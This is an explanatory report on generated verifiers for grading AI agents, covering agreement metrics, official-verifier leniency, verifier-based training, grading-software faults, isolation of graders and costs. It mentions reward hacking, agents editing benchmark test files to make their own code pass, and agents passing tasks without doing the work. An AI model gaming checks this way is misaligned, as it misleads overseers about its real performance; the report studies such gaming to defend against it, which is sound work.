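1. Infer the expected result from the task alone, since there is no reference answer to copy.
2. Check observable results, and leave open any detail that the task leaves open.
3. Fail an attempt that did nothing, did the task wrongly or only claims success.
4. Pass correct work even if its wording, order or format is unusual.
5. Never write a verifier that always passes or always fails.
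6. Don't use the network, search for official tests or rely on remembered answers.
7. Handle missing or malformed data without crashing, and always deliver a program.
8. Use the weakest comparison that still separates correct attempts from wrong ones.
9. Before finishing, confirm that the program is in the right place, loads and contains the required function.

The principles on weak comparisons and the final self-check came from 32 rounds of trial changes to Veritas. A model or the researchers proposed each change, and the researchers kept it only if it improved agreement with the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. They kept four, two of which affected only benchmarks outside the reported results.

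### Certifying the labels

Researchers need attempts whose correct verdict they already know to score a generated verifier. Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts of the benchmark's official verifiers as labels. Because official verifiers also make mistakes, the researchers first tested each one and used only the verdicts of those that passed.

For τ²-bench, they started with the reference solution and derived other attempts from it. One did nothing. Others left out a step or changed an argument slightly, and should fail. Others added something harmless, such as an extra lookup, and should pass. The full procedure has five conditions:

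- The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
- If the researchers delete one of its checks, some attempt exposes the deletion.
- A person reviews every unexpected verdict and decides whether the attempt or the verifier is at fault.
- Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues applied all five to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. They skipped the deletion test and the repetitions for Terminal-Bench and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science.

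The researchers tested 146 τ²-bench tasks and excluded 57. On 33 of these, the official verifier accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a wrong argument, and it caught only 53% of such attempts on average. On the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. Of the remaining 89 tasks, the researchers held back 27 for later and could not prepare four. On Terminal-Bench, they excluded half of the 66 tasks, mostly because the reference solution failed or produced no verdict on their machines.

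Zhang and colleagues used the 58 remaining τ²-bench tasks and SWE-bench Verified while designing Veritas, so neither is an independent test. Results on the two terminal benchmarks, which they added after finalizing the design, are better evidence of how Veritas handles unfamiliar tasks.

### Agreement beyond chance

Because high agreement is easy to reach when most attempts have the same label, Zhang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

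κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of attempts on which the verdict matches the label, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance.

Suppose the official verifier passes 40 of 100 attempts. A generated verifier passes 30: 25 of those 40 and 5 of the other 60. The two agree on 25 passes and 55 fails, so pₒ is 0.80. If the generated verifier's 30 passes were random, both would on average pass 12% of the attempts (0.3 × 0.4) and both fail 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is then 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57. A verifier that failed every attempt would agree with the official one on 60 of them, but its kappa would be zero.

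Sometimes a verifier crashes or the model never delivers one. Zhang and colleagues count each missing verdict as the opposite of the label. If the verifier in the example crashed on ten attempts that it would have judged correctly, five good and five bad, agreement would drop to 70% and kappa to 0.35. This penalty is harsh but reasonable, since a developer can't use a verifier that doesn't run. On Terminal-Bench, the pi harness's verifiers had the highest kappa of any harness on the attempts they judged, 0.671, but 67 of the 189 attempts got no verdict, which reduced their kappa to 0.048.

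### How well the verifiers agreed

The main experiment used one model, GLM-5.2, with Veritas and seven ordinary harnesses. The table gives kappa with missing verdicts counted as errors.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the verifier reads | OpenCode without the additions | Best ordinary harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | Messages, database before and after | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.787 |
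| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | The repaired code | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | Final files | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex) | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 39 | Final files | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | 0.548 |

Veritas had the highest score on all four benchmarks, but its leads over the best alternative are small, and each result comes from a single run. When Zhang and colleagues ran plain Claude Code twice on τ²-bench, its scores differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead of 0.061 there. Veritas improves on plain OpenCode by more, 0.224 on τ²-bench and 0.129 on Terminal-Bench. The choice of harness matters, since the seven ordinary harnesses scored from 0.164 to 0.726 on τ²-bench with the same model.

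The additions don't help every harness equally. When Zhang and colleagues added them to Codex and Claude Code, scores rose in five of eight comparisons. Claude Code's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 0.238 to 0.586, higher than that of Veritas, largely because it now finished verifiers that it had previously left incomplete. Its score on τ²-bench fell from 0.726 to 0.688.

Removing one addition at a time from Veritas on τ²-bench had very different effects:

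| Version | Kappa on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.726 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 |
| None of the three (plain OpenCode) | 0.563 |

Without the principles, Veritas did much worse than OpenCode with no additions. The model used the extra information to write more checks, and these rejected more correct attempts, as expected when a run must pass every check. The loss from removing the evidence list is small enough to be chance here, but on SWE-bench Verified, removing it lowered kappa from 0.741 to 0.579 (in a separate run from the one in the main table). Most of that loss came from missing verdicts, which rose from 15 to 46. Agreement on the attempts that got a verdict barely changed.

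Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the harness from each model's developer. Veritas scored higher on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex scored higher on all three benchmarks that gave usable results, by 0.720 to 0.692 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.311 to 0.277 on Terminal-Bench and 0.540 to 0.423 on TB-Science. On the fourth, τ²-bench, GPT-5.6-sol wrote verifiers for all 11 airline tasks but almost none of the 47 banking tasks, with either harness. Veritas runs on OpenCode, so the reversal could mean that what Veritas adds to OpenCode hurts GPT-5.6-sol, or only that Codex suits the model better than OpenCode does.

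### Correct work rejected

Generated verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted 15 of the 33 reference solutions, or 45%. They rejected at least 11 of the other 18, since only seven attempts of any kind lacked a verdict.

If missing verdicts count as errors, the published rates imply that Veritas correctly classified 35 of the 67 correct attempts and 111 of the 122 wrong ones. That is 77% agreement, compared with 65% for failing every attempt.

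One cause is that the model tries to solve the task and then treats its own answer as correct. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent is given protein sequences with some positions marked as having an unnamed feature, and must predict which positions have it in six new sequences. Qwen3.7-Plus, running in its developer's own harness, wrote a verifier that predicted the answer with a rule fitted to the examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also in its developer's harness, wrote one that contained a guessed answer. Both predictions were wrong, so both verifiers rejected the reference solution. In Veritas, Qwen3.7-Plus also planned to solve the task first, but later wrote "I don't need to solve the problem myself". Its verifier checked only the format and whether each predicted position held cysteine, the amino acid found at every marked position in the examples.

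Veritas's verifier agreed with the official one on all seven attempts in that task, but the six wrong attempts were easy to catch because each had either no answer file or a damaged one. An agent that chose the wrong cysteines would have produced an intact file and passed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed most of their attempts and that real ones may be harder to judge. The results may therefore understate how often generated verifiers accept plausible but wrong work.

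When the task is to write a program, a verifier can often test the program on new inputs whose answers are known. In one TB-Science task, the program must locate damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The workspace starts with a placeholder that always returns the center of the plate. Plain OpenCode's verifier supplied signals from an undamaged plate and checked only that the answer was a point on it, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's verifier simulated damage at three known points and required the program to locate each within 3 centimeters. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed.

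Official verifiers, by contrast, tend to be too lenient. On *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, a model searched the verifiers' code for faults, and a second model tried to refute each finding. Of the 158 findings that survived, 91 would make a verifier too lenient and 29 too strict. One verifier gives full marks to a transaction report that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer", because the verifier compares only five totals. On the coding benchmark *DeepSWE*, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with a section removed. That experiment could only reveal leniency. The τ²-bench attempts tested for both leniency and strictness, and in those attempts no official verifier rejected a harmless variation.

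The difference probably comes from what each author can test the verifier on. A benchmark writer usually has a reference solution and will notice if the verifier rejects it, but doesn't have to try wrong solutions. Veritas's model can use the untouched starting state as a wrong attempt but has no correct solution to test, so an overly strict check can go unnoticed.

Leniency in the official verifiers also affects the measurements. Certification removes only the faults that the researchers' attempts expose, so some labels may still be wrong. If a generated verifier correctly rejects an attempt that the official one wrongly accepts, the disagreement lowers the generated verifier's kappa.

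### Verifiers as a training signal

Developers use verifiers in two main types of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded runs that the verifier helped select. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

A false acceptance can train the model to do bad work in both cases. In reinforcement learning, the damage can grow because a model that finds a flaw in the verifier earns more reward by exploiting it again, which is called reward hacking. The effect of false rejections depends on their pattern. If the verifier fails every attempt at a task, the model learns nothing from that task because no attempt scores better than another. If the verifier rejects correct reports only when they use an unusual format, the model learns to avoid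 that format.

A strict verifier can still let bad runs into the training data. If 30 of 100 recorded runs are good, a verifier with the error rates Veritas had on Terminal-Bench would keep about 16 of them and up to 6 of the 70 bad ones, so more than a quarter of the training set could be bad runs.

### Testing the verifier while building the task

Some pipelines generate both the tasks and the verifiers. Their developers control the starting state and can often produce a correct run before they need the verifier, so they can test the verifier in ways that aren't available to Veritas.

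For Davinci-Tool, Yuan and colleagues generated 191 simulated systems in areas such as healthcare, finance and online shopping. For each task, a model writes a starting state, a request and a set of checks. Software then runs the checks for requested changes against the starting state, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. If a check already passes, the pipeline regenerates or revises it. This test can't detect other errors in the checks. For example, a check that looks for the wrong invoice number fails on the starting state, as it should, but also fails every correct run.

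Yuan and colleagues reverse the process for software that other people wrote. An agent first explores the software and achieves some result, and a model then writes a request for that result. A new run from the same starting state has to reach the same final state or, when the task is only to retrieve information, give the answer that the exploration found. The exploration ensures that the task is possible, but the comparison can still reject other acceptable outcomes.

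*WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reference run that a model judge has accepted. Another model uses that run to write checks and a rubric, then tries the checks on the run's records and revises them. Later runs don't have to follow the same sequence of calls. When agents fail a task, a model examines the records to decide whether the agent, the environment, the task or the verifier was at fault. It treats disagreement between the checks and the rubric score as a sign that the verifier may need revision. Another model then revises only the faulty part, and new runs test the result.

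This can repair a check that no correct run could pass. But the pipeline relies on model judges both to accept the reference run and to score the rubric. If the judges misread the request in the same way, the revisions could make the checks match that mistake.

Before reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues also filtered 5,000 new task-verifier pairs. An agent attempted each task 16 times, and both the verifier and a model judge scored the attempts. The researchers kept a pair only if the two sets of scores were sufficiently correlated, which left 1,954 pairs, or 39%. Some of the rejected verifiers may have been correct, because the judge could have scored the attempts wrongly. Also, if all 16 attempts at a very easy or very hard task received the same score, there would be no correlation to calculate.

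*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between agents. One builds the workspace and completes the task to obtain a reference answer. Another writes the verifier in its own sandbox, where it can read the builder's files but not change them. This second agent is instructed to recompute the important values from the source data before trusting the reference answer. Separating the agents makes the task and the verifier less likely to share a mistake, though both agents may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

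The second agent then tests its verifier on a correct completion, the untouched workspace and deliberately spoiled outputs, such as missing or malformed files, wrong key values and files that contradict each other. If the verifier rejects the correct completion, the agent has to find the fault and may not simply weaken the check. A third agent performs the task itself and repeats the tests. The pipeline discards tasks that still have problems after a set number of revisions.

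These tests catch false acceptances better than false rejections, because they try the verifier on many kinds of spoiled output but only one correct completion. A verifier can accept that completion and still reject other correct work. Adding harmless variations, as Zhang and colleagues did when certifying τ²-bench, would help reveal such false rejections.

Zou and colleagues say that larger human audits are needed to measure how often their verifiers wrongly accept or reject work. They kept 24,732 of 77,729 runs after filtering, but that share doesn't measure the verifiers' accuracy, because the filter also removed runs with incomplete records or unsupported claims of success. Many of the other removed runs may have failed the task.

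### How much of the training gain comes from the verifier

Training with the first of these pipelines, Cowork-Gym, raised three models' average scores on six benchmarks by 4.1 to 8.7 points. Training on Davinci-Tool's demonstrations raised its main model's score on τ²-bench from 52.4% to 85.1%. But these gains come from the new tasks and the recorded runs as well as the verifiers. To measure the verifiers' contribution, researchers have to keep everything else the same.

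*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) comes closest. It introduces WorkForge, which generates professional tasks from real files and writes both code checks and criteria for a model judge. The researchers selected three training sets of 1,000 runs from the same pool, each with a different rule, and trained the same model on each set:

| Rule for selecting runs | Score on *Agents' Last Exam* | Score on APEX-Agents |
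|---|---|---|
| Code score of at least 0.7 | 14.89 | 10.92 |
| Model judge's score of at least 0.7 | 15.62 | 11.18 |
| Average of the two at least 0.7 | 22.11 | 15.39 |

Using both scores produced a clearly better agent than using either alone. The reason is not obvious, because the combined rule isn't always stricter. It accepts a run that gets 1.0 from the code and 0.4 from the judge, which the judge's score alone would exclude. In a separate experiment in the same paper, an agent trained on 1,000 runs drawn at random from the full training collection scored about 15.7 on *Agents' Last Exam*. If the two pools of runs were similar, selecting by one score did no better than choosing runs at random.

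The selected sets may also have differed in ways unrelated to quality, such as run length. Training on 1,000 long runs instead of 1,000 short ones raised the score on *Agents' Last Exam* from 13.3 to 17.5, so if the combined rule happened to select longer runs, that would explain part of its advantage. The WorkForge researchers also say that experts did little to calibrate the verifiers, which mostly check the finished files.

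WEFT provides evidence on whether to reward an agent for a whole run or for each part of it. Its long tasks consist of smaller ones, each with its own verifier. Mao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on an average score for the whole run with training that rewarded each small task separately, using the same starting model, tasks and verifiers. On τ²-bench, the larger of two models scored 64.0% before reinforcement learning, 63.2% after training on whole-run scores and 67.6% after training on separate verdicts. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with 59.7%, 56.6% and 62.3%. A whole-run score gives every step the same credit, including the bad steps of a mostly successful run.

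WEFT's revision experiment is harder to interpret because the revisions could change environments and task details as well as verifiers. Three rounds of revision raised scores on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 points, with the task set and number of attempts held constant. But the share of tool calls that returned errors also fell, from 1.76% to 0.96%, so better-working tools could explain much of the gain.

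Yuan and colleagues used verifiers to compare individual decisions. They paused a run at a chosen step, restored the saved state several times and let the model try different next actions. Each branch ran to the end, and the verifier judged the result. If one branch passed and another failed, the two actions became a training pair, with the action from the passing branch preferred. Training on 1,150 pairs added 3.1 points on τ²-bench, 2.2 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and 3.4 on MCP-Atlas, or three more tasks out of 89. These results suggest that the verdicts were useful for training, but showing whether executable checks work better than a model judge would have required a comparison with pairs labeled by one.

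None of these experiments trains agents on the same attempts using verifiers whose error rates are known to differ. Such an experiment would show how much a verifier's accuracy matters for training, and whether false rejections do less harm than false acceptances. Zhang and colleagues plan to use generated verifiers in a self-improvement loop to test whether closer agreement with the official verdicts leads to better agents.

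## Costs, upkeep and faults compared with fixed answers

A verifier with the right checks can still produce a wrong score if the software around it never runs it or gives it the wrong environment. Such faults are less likely with an answer key, because a single function compares two strings. Grading an agent takes much more software to decide when a run has ended, record the agent's actions, rebuild databases and add up costs, and developers keep changing all of it.

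### Runs that nobody graded

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents the leaderboard, HAL, which runs agents on several benchmarks with shared software, as a way to make results comparable and avoid common bugs. On τ-bench's airline tasks, HAL has results for nine models in both an agent program written for τ-bench and a general-purpose one. The general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are worse at customer service.

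Liu (2026; not the Liu who led the work on TOBench) traced the gap to the grading in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. τ-bench grades a run only if it ends with the agent transferring the customer to a human or the simulated customer sending a stop signal. The specialized agent nearly always reached one of these endings, so the software graded 98% of its runs. The general agent often sent a closing message, got no stop signal and quit, so the software graded only 51% of its runs and recorded the rest as failures.

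Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agent's logged actions and applying τ-bench's own rule. The general agent's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared. The general agent still trailed with seven of the nine models, but by three points or less with five of those seven.

Some of the recovered passes are not evidence of good work. Most came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, which are better evidence, the pass rate rose from 28% to 33% because 23 ungraded runs previously counted as failures had made the required change. The new grades make the comparison between the two agents fairer, but they are as lenient as τ-bench itself.

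### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

HAL also publishes what each run cost. A request to a model can pass through two layers of logging that each record the same reply, and HAL's software added up both records. Liu found that HAL had reported exactly twice the true usage in 70 of 134 runs and the correct amount in 46. One row lists $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99. Because only some of the costs are doubled, readers can't rely on the listed costs to tell which agent was cheaper.

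Many of the stored trajectories also list the grader's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the agent's own environment, which also caused the inflated scores that Chen corrected, and the environment adds those actions to the agent's list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution. A verifier that searched these records for required steps would pass an agent that had taken none. Deleting the last few actions doesn't always remove the grader's, because in some records they are in the middle.

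### Grading old runs again

When developers correct a verifier, they can re-grade saved runs with the new version so that old and new scores remain comparable. Liu did this with public τ²-bench runs and found that re-grading can itself change the ranking or go wrong.

One update corrected the grading of the banking tasks, and the developers announced it and published scores from before and after. In the re-graded runs that Liu compared, no pass became a fail, but one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another update changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without a warning that scores would no longer be comparable. On 800 saved runs, it changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Changes in models' scores ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 2.5, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

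The largest error came from a misread setting. Some telecom runs use a "solo" mode and must be replayed in an environment that includes the customer's tools. The re-grading program identified this mode by one agent's name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without those tools, and every replayed call to them failed. The newer version of the program printed a warning for each call but still reported a score as usual. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A file from the agent the program recognized kept its original score.

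### Safeguards for the grading software

Liu proposes checks that need only a few lines of code each:

- Publish the share of runs graded next to the score. "30% passed, 51% graded" would have warned readers about the general agent.
- Count each model reply once, and publish the ratio of all logged usage to that count. A ratio of exactly two suggests double counting.
- Label every recorded action with whoever made it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
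- Record which version of the grader and the task data produced each score. After re-grading, publish the verdicts that changed, and report an error instead of a score if too many replayed calls return something different from the original.
- Put a list of known errors inside the data files, because people who have already downloaded them may never see a notice on a website.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the three faults in their own records and posted notices within five weeks. By early November 2026, they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived files. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so it isn't clear how common such faults are. Both leaderboards publish their runs, and an outsider couldn't have found any of the errors from the scores alone.

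Harness Lab, which Vaghasiya and colleagues built for their audit, already implements part of this advice. It fixes the versions of the benchmark code, local patches and data for each run, keeps the raw output, and stores human verdicts separately from the official ones. It can also line up two runs of the same task and show the first turn where they differ.

### Keeping the grader away from the agent

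Grading a program usually means running code that the agent wrote. If the tests run where the agent worked, any test, tool or setting it changed there, deliberately or by accident, can affect the result. Claw-Eval reduces this risk by adding its grading scripts only after the agent has stopped, but it still runs them in the agent's sandbox.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) introduces SplitBench, which keeps the agent's work, the tests and the grading separate. The agent works in one environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed in certain folders into a fresh environment without network access and runs them on test inputs. A trusted program outside both environments holds the expected answers and checks whether the outputs are right.

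In one task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives every second letter. The test environment receives the expression, runs it in the agent's version of the language and returns "ace". Only the trusted program has the expected answer, and it compares the returned value with that answer, so a report from the test environment that "all tests passed" would not affect the result.

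Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert 202 existing tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this design, keeping the original tests. The agents succeeded with 180. Fourteen of the others don't fit the design, for instance because the result is a running service or the task sets a speed target. The remaining eight couldn't be converted for practical reasons, such as their size.

The separation hardly changed the verdicts. When both graders judged the same files, they agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had edited the test files to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader ran those files, while SplitBench ran the benchmark's own tests. In five others, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passes. The agents also worked at about the same speed under both systems. One agent's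 median time per attempt was 157 seconds under SplitBench and 152 under the original software, and the other's was 280 and 279.

Separation protects the grading but leaves flaws in the original tests. In at least 34 of the 180 converted tasks, those tests accept work that doesn't solve the task, so SplitBench does too. SplitBench also can't yet grade tasks whose result is the state of a running system, as in many desktop tasks. For those, developers can keep the services and their logs outside the agent's sandbox, as Claw-Eval does, and read the final state from there.

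### What it costs to write and audit a verifier

Published figures for labor usually cover a whole benchmark, and much of the work is not programming. Two PhD students spent about a month collecting realistic cases and input files for TOBench. They discarded about two-thirds, which left around 200 cases, and unreliable tools later reduced the benchmark to 100 tasks. Assuming a 160-hour working month, collection took a little over three hours per finished task, not counting the time to write verifiers. Liu and colleagues don't report how long people spent reviewing the criteria and auditing the scripts.

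SplitBench gives the closest figure for the cost of a single verifier. Converting and reviewing a task took AI agents a median of just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices, or about $3,000 for all 180 tasks. These figures exclude the coordinating agents and later changes to the rules. The converting agent started with a working set of tests and a reference solution, whereas someone writing a new verifier must first decide what counts as success.

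The $10 includes review by a second AI agent, which found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions but still approved two with serious mistakes. One verifier didn't check the server the agent was supposed to set up, and the other had the expected answer in a comment in its code. Houlamy and colleagues say a careful human reader would have noticed both, and recommend human review unless the developers test every conversion by attacking it. An hour of an engineer's time would probably cost several times as much as the model, so human review may now be the most expensive part of writing a verifier.

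Besides reading a verifier's code, people can audit it by judging some of the runs it graded. Experts needed 10.8 minutes per run in the 496-task audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. At that rate, testing one verifier on ten runs would take nearly two hours, and doing the same for all 100 TOBench tasks would take 180 hours. That is a lot for a small research group, but a sample of the tasks would be enough to show whether the verifiers tend to be too strict or too lenient.

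### What it costs to run

A full run of TOBench takes 3 to 8 hours on a four-core machine running two tasks at a time. At the average costs Liu and colleagues report for models they paid for, 100 tasks cost between $14 and $303. Agents spend those hours completing the tasks, so replacing the verifiers with answer keys would not shorten the run.

HAL's figures are similar. Kapoor and colleagues report 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That may be too high, since the costs Liu checked were 36.5% above the true amount overall. If the $40,000 total had the same error, the real cost would be about $29,000.

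A program that reads a spreadsheet or queries a database costs almost nothing to run. A verifier becomes expensive when it calls a large model for many checks or uses an agent to investigate the run. Verification also takes developers' time. According to Kapoor and colleagues, before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and running it one task at a time could take weeks. HAL reduced both to hours, with the runs spread across hundreds of virtual machines, but its developers had to build the software to manage those machines.

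### Software and data that change

A finished verifier can stop working without anyone editing it. Kapoor and colleagues report that several agent programs broke when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two models. Some companies also replaced the model behind a name without telling users, so two runs a month apart can test different models.

Live data also complicates re-grading. Suppose a TOBench verifier compares an agent's weather report with the current forecast, and developers find a bug in the verifier three months later. They can fix the code, but unless they saved the forecast from the original run, they have to run the agent again. Verifiers that query live services should therefore save each reply with the verdict.

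Scores published under the same benchmark name are also not always comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on only the 484 of 500 tasks that the research group could validate on its own systems. An agent that solved 400 of those 484 would score 82.6%, but its score on the full benchmark would be 80% if it failed the other 16. Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its agent software in February 2026, so higher scores after that date may not be due to better models.

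### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a carefully checked set of executable tests can become outdated. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to each problem. OpenAI removed the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw, mostly tests that might reject correct fixes or descriptions that were too vague. In August 2024, it released 500 of the rest and warned that models had probably seen some of them already, because they came from public code.

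OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

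In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name or doesn't need it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't ask for. One description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

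The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because they were hard for o3, so it isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If no agent could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only about 3 points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

Some agents did pass problems of this kind, which was the other reason for retiring the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so the models had seen those problems in training. By then, a model could score higher by remembering more of the benchmark, without being better at programming.

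OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited those tasks, found about 30% of them broken, and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. It added that better models now make such flaws easier to find.

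Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so others can't recalculate old scores without the flawed tasks. He wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of human review, any unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked solutions and a separate score on the cleaner tasks. This would take little extra work once an audit exists.

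Agents also sometimes pass without doing the work, so maintainers need to review passes as well as failures. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) treat this review as ongoing maintenance. After repairing a task, they confirm that correct solutions still pass, run new attempts and judge any new passes by the same standard. If a repaired task has no legitimate pass, they don't yet consider it ready for reuse.

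### Choosing a method

The table compares the three methods for a typical task, but individual tasks will differ. For example, a verifier for a single file can be simpler than a comparison of a large database.

| | Answer key | Single state check | Per-task verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing cost | Low: find the answer and specify its format | Medium: build an environment that resets, and define the correct final state | High: write criteria and code for each task, then audit both |
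| Running cost | Almost none | Low: reset the environment and compare states | Low for code, higher with model judges or live services |
| Repeatability | Same answer, same verdict | Same if the starting state and software are fixed | Same for code reading stored records; model judges and live data can change the verdict |
| Tolerance of valid alternatives | Accepts any method but usually only one answer | Accepts any method but usually only one final state | Can accept several methods and results, if the author allows for them |
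| Upkeep | Replace answers that change or leak | Also update the environment and the expected state | Also maintain the scripts, tools and any model judge |
| Ease of inspection | Easy: read the question and the key | Fairly easy: read the list of differences | Harder: read the code and several records, though separate check results help |

A fixed answer is the better choice when the user wants a fact, the fact won't change, and how the agent finds it doesn't matter. The answer should also be hard to guess and have one agreed form, as in GAIA. For such a question, a per-task verifier would add code that can fail and would seldom correct a wrong verdict.

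Fixed answers also take less time to write, so a team can create more tasks. With 100 hours, a team could write 400 questions if each answer key takes 15 minutes, or 33 tasks if each verifier takes three hours. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 400 questions and 17 with 33 tasks. The larger set is far better for comparing two similar agents, if answering questions is the skill the team wants to measure.

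A travel company might use all three methods. If a manager asks how many bookings customers cancelled in March, the company can compare the agent's number with an answer key computed from a stored copy of the database. If the manager asks the agent to cancel a booking, comparing the database before and after is enough. If the agent must also get the customer's consent first and explain the refund correctly, the company needs a verifier that reads the conversation and the tool log.
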